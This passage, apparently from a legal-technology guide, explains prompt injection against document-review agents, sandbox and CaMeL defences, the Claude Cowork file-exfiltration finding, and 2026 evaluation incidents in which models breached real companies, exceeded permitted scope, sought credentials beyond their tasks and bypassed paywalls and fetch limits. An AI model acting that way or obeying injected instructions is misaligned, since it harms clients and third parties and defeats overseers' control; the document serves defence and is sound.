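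The wording of the Brazilian instruction suggests that its target may have been the opposing law firm rather than the court that caught it. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the lawyers may have hoped to weaken a reply drafted by the other side's AI. The case also shows that fear of professional discipline doesn't stop every lawyer from trying this.

### Screening and capability

Lee and Wood use the three incidents to distinguish screening, which is any inspection of a document before the model works on it, from capability, which is what a tool can do with the model's output. Connecticut's courts needed no screening because no model was processing the documents. Galileu screened the petition successfully. Vincent apparently had no screening that caught the hidden quotation, and its output could run as code in a lawyer's browser.

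The distinction helps a firm decide where to focus its effort. In the bonus case, an injection that gets past the screen can leak the file if the agent can send email; otherwise, it can only spoil labels. Lee and Wood therefore advise firms to rank tools by what they can execute rather than by what they can read.

They also advise firms to check documents on entry instead of checking the AI's answers. This makes sense for summaries, because a lawyer who reads a bland summary can't tell that a hidden sentence made it bland. The advice is incomplete for Vincent, because software that displays every answer as plain text would have stopped the false login page even if all screening had failed.

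White text is fairly easy to catch. Software can turn each page into an image, read the visible words from it, and compare them with the text stored in the file. Alston Privacy suggests pasting the text of a PDF into a plain text editor, a manual check that works for one motion but not for 3,100 emails.

According to LLRX, injections can also appear in ordinary prose, quoted correspondence or a file's metadata. A screen then has to identify the purpose of a sentence, which is hard in legal files because they contain many commands. An email in the bonus case might tell a colleague to "forward this to payroll and delete your copy". That is probably evidence, and a filter that removed it would hide what the lawyers are looking for.

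*AutoDojo* (2026) measured this trade-off with a filter called PIGuard and the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10 percent to zero, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

A law firm's screen should set suspicious documents aside and alert a person, as Galileu did. It should also keep the original intact, because hidden text may be important evidence of misconduct.

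Lawyers can also help by giving precise instructions, such as asking an agent to find the meeting date in an email rather than to "deal with" the email. *AutoDojo* found that attacks generally succeeded more often when the user left more decisions to the agent. In banking tasks with one undefended model, attacks succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when requests were most open-ended and 13.9 percent when they were fully specified.

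### How often injections succeed in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, text in a marketing email caused an agent to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed it from the user in its final answer.

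Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that most real attackers lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Those models are now old. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the organisers have repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, gives newer results on 1,804 attacks selected from such competitions. Each rate below is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

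| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, although the security company Gray Swan ran the tests. Developers may also have had different safeguards switched on. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, so these results describe the previous version.

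Tests that reuse known attacks probably make models look safer than they are. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87 percent of attempts succeeded. Adding software that inspects incoming material for injections reduced the success rate to 12.80 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive toward the attacker, because it trained on the same scenarios and real attackers seldom get so many tries.

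Every successful attack in that test was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's safeguards against hacking had automatically rerouted about 64 percent of the requests. A firm that chooses a product for its model's resistance to prompt injection should ask which other models may handle its requests.

None of these tests used legal files. Document review is probably closest to the tests in which agents use ordinary tools such as email and search. No attacks of that kind succeeded against Fable 5.1 in the table's benchmark, but in the earlier competition they succeeded more often than attacks on programming agents or agents that operate a screen.

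### Why a one percent risk adds up

If a firm's agent reads *n* hostile documents and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 percent success rate and 100 hostile documents, that chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| Success rate per hostile document | 10 documents | 100 documents | 1,000 documents |
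|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The chance of at least one success is about 63 percent whenever the success rate is small and the expected number of successes is one, which is why LLRX got the same figure for 10,000 attempts at 0.01 percent. Only hostile documents count as attempts, and the 3,100 emails in the bonus case may include none.

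The true chance could be lower than the formula gives, because similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together. If all 100 documents are copies of one spam email and the model ignores the first, it will probably ignore the rest. If the attacks always succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would stay at 1 percent. Test results show some of this effect. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt in one setting where the agent operated a screen. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98 percent by the twentieth, but the measured rate was 78.6 percent after 200, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

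The average number of successes is the same, but they fall on fewer days, and on those days the attack may work on every copy. If the same spam is in the mailboxes of 50 clients, one successful wording could affect 50 matters.

The true chance could also be higher, because attackers learn from failure. Someone whose first ten emails fail can reword the eleventh, which may then have a much better chance of working than the first. Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, on the other models, between 44 and 81 percent worked. An opponent in a long lawsuit has many chances to send documents, though repeated attempts make detection more likely if somebody reads the alerts.

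### Separating reading from acting

Better models reduce *p*, but a firm can also design the system to limit what a successful injection can do. The basic design splits the agent into two models. One reads untrusted documents but can't act, and the other decides on actions without ever seeing those documents. The developer Simon Willison proposed this pattern in 2023.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a detailed version. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts. Suppose a lawyer on the bonus case asks the agent to find the records vendor's latest email and send the delivery date to a paralegal.

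1. A planning model sees the lawyer's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, has the date extracted and sends the date to the paralegal.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a reading model, which has no tools, and asks it for the date.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The planning model doesn't see the answer.
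5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policies and allows or refuses the action.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the case file to a stranger, only the reading model receives that instruction, and it can't forward anything. The program has only one step that sends anything, and the recipient is the paralegal.

The attacker can still make the reading model return a false date. A request to send a document to whatever address the email gives is more dangerous, because the attacker could supply their own address without changing the plan. The tags are meant to prevent this. A policy could block client documents from being sent to any address taken from an outsider's email until a lawyer approves it.

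### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where several agents share the work. Without CaMeL, an average of 12.9 percent of injections succeeded, compared with 0.2 percent when each agent ran it separately. The tests used no security policies, so this result comes from separating the plan from the documents, not from the tags.

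CaMeL's protection reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the security test even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show it would resist stronger, adaptive attacks.

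Much of the drawback comes from having the planning model write its program before anyone has opened the documents, which requires knowing in advance what format each tool's results will have. Document review often depends on unexpected details, such as the executives calling the bonus "the Q2 true-up". CaMeL could search for that phrase only if the plan already included a step to extract other names for the bonus and search for each one. It suits routine jobs, such as extracting dates from 500 contracts, better than open-ended investigation.

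The separation can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A hidden instruction in the applicant database couldn't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, whose planning model treated that message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. When the researchers passed instructions and data between agents separately, no attack in their test succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average.

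CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as requiring a privilege review before any document production. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire plan before it runs and sends any plan that breaks a rule back to the planning model for repair. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

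Even with perfect separation, the reading model can still give wrong answers. Hidden text in the bonus case could lead it to label the company lawyer's advice as not privileged. If the plan moves every email with that label into the folder for the other side, the attacker has leaked the advice through a step the firm approved. A lawyer still has to check the production before the firm sends it, and a policy that blocks anything from the legal department's mailbox would help.

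A firm that uses CaMeL also needs a sandbox for code that bypasses the approved tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the two as complementary. If a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send client data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message because of where the data came from.

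## Claude Cowork: how a sandbox works and how files could still leave

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs the code it writes in a sandbox. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor showed that a hidden instruction could make it send a user's files to a stranger. Cowork did not have to break out of the sandbox to do this, because the files left through an address that the sandbox had to allow.

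### The layers of a sandbox

Code that an agent writes, such as the program that removes duplicate emails in the bonus case, can bypass checks on the agent's tool calls. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends enforcing limits at the operating-system level, which every program must go through to open a file or a network connection.

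| Layer | What it stops in the bonus case |
|---|---|
| Separation from the rest of the computer | The program tampering with other software on the lawyer's laptop |
| Limits on folders | The program opening other clients' files or changing the original emails |
| Limits on addresses | The program sending emails to an unknown server |
| Credentials kept outside | An attacker stealing the token for the firm's document store |
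| Deletion at the end | The next client's task finding emails left over from this one |

The lightest kind of separation is a restricted process, in which the program runs on the ordinary operating system but is blocked from files and network addresses that aren't on a list. A container also gives the program its own view of the files, network and running software, which hides the rest of the computer. Restricted processes and containers both share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw there could let hostile code out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and hostile code that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software that runs the virtual machine.

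Stronger separation can be slower. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests before they reach the real kernel, but can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. A firm might notice the slowdown when processing three million emails, though not 3,100. Virtual machines can also have flaws. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers got out of Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac in July 2026, and that people who still run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they tighten its settings.

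The firm chooses which folders appear inside the sandbox and what the agent may do with them. In a read-only folder, the agent can read the emails but not alter them. An overlay lets the agent edit files but stores its changes separately, so a person can inspect them before applying or discarding them. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must check where the shortcut leads before allowing access.

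NVIDIA considers it mandatory to stop agents from changing their own configuration files, because these can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox. Configuration files from strangers are also dangerous. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reported flaws in Claude Code, its programming agent, that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In one, the agent read a settings file in the folder at startup and ran a command from it. Anthropic changed Claude Code to leave such files unread until the user accepts the folder. A law firm receives folders from strangers whenever the other side delivers documents, so it should remove any agent settings from the working copy before an agent opens the folder.

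An outbound allowlist usually works through a proxy, a program that forwards requests only to listed addresses. The proxy should normally run outside the sandbox, where the agent's code can't alter it. Because most traffic is encrypted, a simple proxy sees only the destination name a program gives. Anthropic warns that code can sometimes get around the proxy's check and reach a server that isn't on the list. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but it is harder to manage and becomes another place where client data is readable.

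The proxy can also add tokens to requests, which keeps the tokens outside the sandbox, as in Anthropic's remote sessions. GitHub likewise routes its agents' credentials through proxies outside the agents' containers, according to InfoQ (2026).

An internal test at Anthropic shows why these layers matter even when no document contains an injection. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The safeguards around the model detected nothing suspicious because the request came from the user. A sandbox could have stopped the leak by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the upload. Lawyers also share prompts, and they may paste a long one without reading all of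 it.

Deleting the sandbox after each task removes leftover files and any hostile program that could affect the next task. NVIDIA also accepts rebuilding it on a schedule, such as weekly, but a law firm doing this would need a separate sandbox for each matter. Deletion doesn't remove what the agent has saved elsewhere. If memory is on, details from a Cowork task in the cloud can carry over into later chats, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. Memory is off by default on the Team and Enterprise plans, and a firm with ethical walls should probably leave it off.

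### The January 2026 finding

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test with a folder of confidential real estate files. The user also uploaded a document that looked like helpful instructions for such work but contained a hidden prompt injection. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Cowork sent a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

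Cowork's allowlist blocked almost the whole internet, but it had to include the Anthropic service that Cowork itself depends on. That service also accepted file uploads from any customer and put each file in the account whose key came with the request. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to a permitted address.

PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in the main demonstration. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, which is known to resist injections better, also leaked customer records through the same weakness. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so these tests show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

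Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger found the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork launched. The default network setting there was called "Package managers only", after the services from which programmers download software, but it also allowed connections to Anthropic's own service. Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. By 30 October, Anthropic had acknowledged that this was a mistake. Rehberger proposed that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account, but Cowork launched in January without that protection.

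Anthropic initially relied heavily on users to protect themselves. It warned them that Cowork was a research preview and advised them to watch for suspicious actions and not to give it access to sensitive files. PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison that it is unfair to expect non-programmers to spot a prompt injection. Lawyers who followed the advice about sensitive files could not have used Cowork for most client work. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported two days after the disclosure that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine.

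Anthropic described the repair in May. A proxy inside the virtual machine now checks requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those with the session's own token, so it rejects an outsider's key even though the address is permitted. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one from another customer's program. But code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable the check.

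Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The virtual machine software, which many companies had tested for years, worked, but the allowlist proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed. A firm that assembles its own sandbox should therefore do its most thorough testing on the parts it wrote.

### Whose account receives the data

An outbound allowlist controls which addresses a program can send data to, but not whose account at that address receives it. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", because a program that can contact an address can try to use every function available there.

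A law firm's allowlist could easily have the same gap. Suppose the firm lets the agent's code contact the online store that holds the firm's matter files. If all the store's customers share one address, an injection that includes an outsider's token could get the agent to upload the bonus file to the outsider's account. Some services avoid part of this problem by giving each customer a separate address. SharePoint does this for its sites, but programs can also reach Microsoft 365 data through Microsoft Graph, which uses a shared address.

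Some vendors offer tenant restrictions, which limit the accounts people can use. A tenant is one organisation's area within a shared service. The firm's proxy adds a label to each request listing the permitted organisations, and the vendor blocks access to any others. Anthropic offers this to Enterprise customers and organisations that use its developer console (*Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*). Small firms on a Team plan can't use it, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

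Some of these restrictions don't cover the kind of attack PromptArmor demonstrated, in which the outsider's key arrived inside a document and nobody had to sign in. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* distinguishes between blocking sign-ins to outside accounts and blocking tokens obtained elsewhere and brought in. If the firm's proxy adds the labels, Microsoft's restrictions cover only sign-ins. Protection against imported tokens requires settings on the firm's Windows devices, and Microsoft still describes it as a preview feature.

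A cloud sandbox makes this harder because its traffic leaves from the vendor's servers and doesn't pass through the firm's proxy. The firm has to rely on the vendor to check the account.

For much document work, the firm can avoid the problem by giving the agent's code no network access. A program can remove duplicates, sort emails by date or build a spreadsheet without a network connection. If a task needs outside data, a person can often put it in the folder beforehand.

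### Cowork's protections in late 2026

Cowork's sandbox has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026, according to Harmonic Security. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a separate temporary sandbox for each session, with no access to the firm's internal network. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all outgoing traffic. For Enterprise customers, the sandbox has no network access by default. The only tokens in the sandbox expire within hours, and the tokens for connected services, such as email, never enter it.

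The overview describes the network limit as a list of permitted destinations. It doesn't mention the account check that Anthropic added to the local virtual machine. The cloud version may well have an equivalent, but a firm should ask before allowing any network access.

Running the agent in the cloud protects the lawyer's laptop from the agent's code, but more client data leaves the laptop. Even in a local session, the text that the model reads normally goes to the vendor. In a cloud session, the agent also opens and processes the files on Anthropic's servers. A firm should check whether its clients' terms allow this. Health records are a particular problem, because Harmonic Security reports that Anthropic's business associate agreement doesn't cover Cowork. US health privacy law generally requires such a contract before a vendor handles patient records on behalf of a hospital or its lawyers.

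Existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally, but the sandbox now covers less than it did at first. In the first version, the entire agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside. The agent's file tools and web access now run directly on the laptop, where software checks their permissions. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing all of an agent's operations, because tools outside the sandbox can give attackers a way around it. A firm that wants the stricter design can use cloud sessions or run the whole agent in its own virtual machine.

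Isolation also prevents the firm's own security software from inspecting activity inside the virtual machine or the cloud sandbox. Administrators can export event records, but Anthropic acknowledges that in the local version this is not the same as live monitoring. A firm should test the isolation instead of relying on the vendor's description.

### Connections outside the sandbox

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". The network limits don't apply to web search, web fetching or connectors, which link Cowork to services such as email and document stores. In the bonus case, even if the agent's code had no network access, an injection could still make the agent email the file through a connector the firm had authorised. Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user, sent without approval, were another such authorised channel.

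The log would contain only an authorised request, as with the six agencies' procurement agent. So the firm has to limit the connector itself, by making it read-only or requiring approval for each message.

Mishcon de Reya recommends the "Rule of Two", under which a person should supervise any session that can do all three things LLRX warned about: read untrusted content, access confidential information and act in the outside world. In the bonus case, the firm could label emails in a session with no connectors and write to the records vendor from another session that never sees those emails. Temporary sandboxes suit this approach because they share no files, but a person still has to check anything that moves from the first session to the second.

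Cowork can also operate a computer by clicking and typing. When it does, no sandbox separates it from the applications on the screen, it isn't limited to the connected folders, and it can permanently delete files without the usual prompt. Harmonic Security reports that only the individual Pro and Max plans offer this feature. A sole practitioner might have one of these plans, and so might an employee who uses a personal account for work.

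A sandbox can't check whether the agent's work is right. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes inaccurate and manipulated output and treats it as the user's responsibility. The firm in the bonus case has to give the other side a privilege log, a list describing the documents it has withheld. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5) requires enough detail to assess each claim of privilege without revealing the privileged information. An agent could reveal the company lawyer's advice by describing the lawyer's email as "advice that the bonus is owed". The sandbox wouldn't block this entry, because the agent is supposed to produce the log. Only a lawyer reading the log closely would catch the mistake before the firm sent it.

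### Working on copies

In US litigation, a party generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. For electronic documents, this can include metadata, such as who last edited a file and when. If the sales manager claims that the company rewrote its bonus plan after she resigned, the plan's last-modified date could support or undermine her claim. If an agent opens the original and saves it, even without changing a word, it may replace that date with today's.

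The agent should therefore never have access to the original files. A specialist can copy them with tools that preserve their dates, store that copy as read-only, and give the agent a second copy. Dragging the files to another folder is unreliable because ordinary copying can change some of the dates.

The specialist should also calculate each file's hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the firm can later show that a copy matches the original. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify copied data on this basis, so the firm may not have to call a witness at trial. But the hash doesn't cover dates that the computer stores outside the file, so the specialist has to record those separately.

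Anthropic has offered three modes for folders in Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last mode may not protect evidence, because an agent that can write to a file can presumably replace its contents without deleting it. Only the read-only mode is suitable for preserved evidence, and even then the agent should get a copy.

### Keeping records when the sandbox disappears

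Deleting a sandbox is good security, but it can destroy evidence. Suppose the sales manager threatens to sue, and a human resources manager then uses Cowork to draft a letter refusing the bonus. An early draft concedes that the company owes it. That draft is probably relevant to the lawsuit, even if the company can argue that it is privileged. But Cowork doesn't keep working files after a cloud session unless it has delivered them to the user. A legal hold that tells employees not to delete anything won't save the draft, because the software deletes it automatically.

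If the draft can't be recovered and the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a court order measures to cure any harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost draft was unfavourable, require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of it. A default setting that nobody thought about probably wouldn't show such intent, but switching to disposable sessions just after the threat to sue would look much worse.

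The law firm's own review agent creates different records. Its notes and labels are probably attorney work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that the other side generally can't demand. But the firm may still need them. If the firm accidentally produces a privileged email, the agent's log could help show that the firm took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure. The client may also be entitled to parts of the file when the case ends.

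Cowork saves cloud sessions to the user's account. Since 26 August 2026, Enterprise customers have also been able to retrieve full transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, a connection for record-keeping software. Harmonic Security recommends switching the API on before anyone uses Cowork, because its activity feed doesn't include earlier events. It also warns that the ordinary audit log doesn't include Cowork events. A firm that builds its own agent has to set up its own transcript storage. Anthropic warns developers that without this storage, shutting down a container also destroys the transcript.

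The history of local sessions stays on the user's computer, where administrators can't delete it centrally. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* reports that deleting a session removed the screenshots but left detailed logs from sub-agents on the disk. Those logs could cause trouble at the end of a case, when court orders on confidential documents often require each side to return or destroy what it received from the other.

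The firm should therefore store the records it needs separately from the sandbox. Before the sandbox closes, ordinary software can copy the instructions, the log of tool calls, the file hashes and any drafts that a person used into the matter's folder. The software should delete the sandbox only after confirming that the copy is complete. The firm doesn't have to save every temporary file, since the rule requires reasonable steps. A lawyer should decide what to keep before the agent starts. The saved records need a deletion date, which the firm can suspend if a legal hold applies.

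## The 2026 laboratory tests that reached real companies

A sandbox protects client files only if it is really closed. From July 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models in security tests had entered the systems of real companies. Some had escaped a closed environment, while others had worked in one that everybody wrongly thought was closed.

The tests measure how well a model can hack, so that its developer can choose safeguards before release. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on another machine. Testers switch off many of the normal safeguards to see the model's full ability, so the test environment has to be isolated to protect everyone else.

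### OpenAI's flawed isolation

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test environment had no direct internet access, and its only opening was an internal service for installing software. The models got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service, then took test answers from Hugging Face's live database. OpenAI's first account described the models as fixated on solving the test.

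According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. When the software service failed in early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling that incident didn't know how significant the May observations were. The models entered Hugging Face's systems within days. An OpenAI alert led to an investigation on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first unauthorised access, and staff linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July.

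Unsolvable tasks made the incident worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI's later investigation found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks to seek access and credentials that might help the group. A legal agent can also get an impossible task. If a lawyer on the bonus case asks for the signed copy of the bonus plan and none exists, the agent may search more and more widely. Its instructions should say that "not found" is an acceptable answer.

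### Anthropic's missing isolation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs. All occurred in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online without either company knowing.

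In the most damaging incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

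The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by publication had not noticed the incidents.

The review had also missed some runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as severe.

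| Incidents | Isolation | Earliest known event | Developer's detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In place, but flawed | Late May | 19 July |
| Anthropic, first three | Never in place | April | 24 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | Never in place | January | August |

Meta's case resembles Anthropic's. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Meta confirmed a misconfiguration by its evaluator, which let a model reach the internet and exploit a weakness at an unnamed company. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had also confirmed that Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests.

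### Why the difference matters

Opening an ordinary website from one of Irregular's machines before the tests began would have shown that the isolation was missing. The same check in OpenAI's environment would have found nothing wrong, because the direct route to the internet was blocked. Protection against an unknown flaw requires quick software updates, monitoring that detects unusual traffic, and further barriers behind the first. ComplexDiscovery cites a warning from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler that organisations may choose the wrong remedy if they treat these incidents as one kind of failure.

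A law firm is probably more likely to run an agent without isolation than to have one break out through an unknown flaw. One wrong setting is enough to leave an agent without isolation, and a document-review agent has no instructions to attack anything.

People can also deliberately make isolation looser than it should be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had enabled internet access for its security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. It identified 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the prompt had named the networks in scope and several systems outside it.

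In a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, an outbound allowlist blocked most of the internet but permitted the code-hosting site GitHub for software maintenance. The model found the test's answer key on GitHub. As with Claude Cowork, allowing an address gave the model access to more than the people who approved it had intended.

### What the models made of the evidence

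Anthropic's prompts incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access, and the models tended to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic called this belief "arguably reasonable" and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. In September, Anthropic withdrew that assessment because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

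The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs as real in its written reasoning in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to its harmful plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replies acknowledging that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, much the same as before. A false belief that the systems were simulated therefore can't fully explain what it did. Telling the model bluntly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from using its original route,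 though in 22 percent of those trials it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test included it. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but it kept attacking in most reruns from that point, so its stopping may have been luck.

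Anthropic ultimately concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had acted recklessly, accepting possible harm to finish a narrow task. It called the conduct misaligned and more severe than anything it had previously reported, but not a new kind of failure. It found no attempt to conceal the actions and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

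Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is less critical of the models. It argues that the attack on the company with the shared name shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could have exploited it. The site's weakness explains why the attack succeeded, but not why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that the system was real.

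False premises can easily arise in a law office. Suppose a firm tests the agent in the bonus case on a copied mailbox, with a prompt saying that nothing it does will affect the original, and a paralegal later reuses the prompt with the client's live mailbox. In *The AI Law Professor*, Martin (2026) compares the test models to a new associate who has been told that every file is a training exercise and so treats a live client file as one. Martin, who founded the legal AI company LawDroid, concludes that firms need limits an AI tool can't reason its way past.

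Anthropic now recommends wording boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies even if someone has misconfigured the environment, but it can lose its effect during a long task. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when researchers reminded it of the permitted scope immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

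### What Anthropic changed in October

After the July incidents, Anthropic turned off internet access by default for security tests but allowed exceptions. In October, it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

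Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a further set of cases as much less severe, with minimal effects on the outside world. In these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

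These cases are closer to legal work than the hacking tests. Lawyers use paid databases and submit forms to agencies every day, and a research agent that can't open a paid case report has an incentive to look for a way around the paywall. Bypassing it could breach the firm's contract with the database provider, even if no client information leaked.

### How to check that a sandbox is closed

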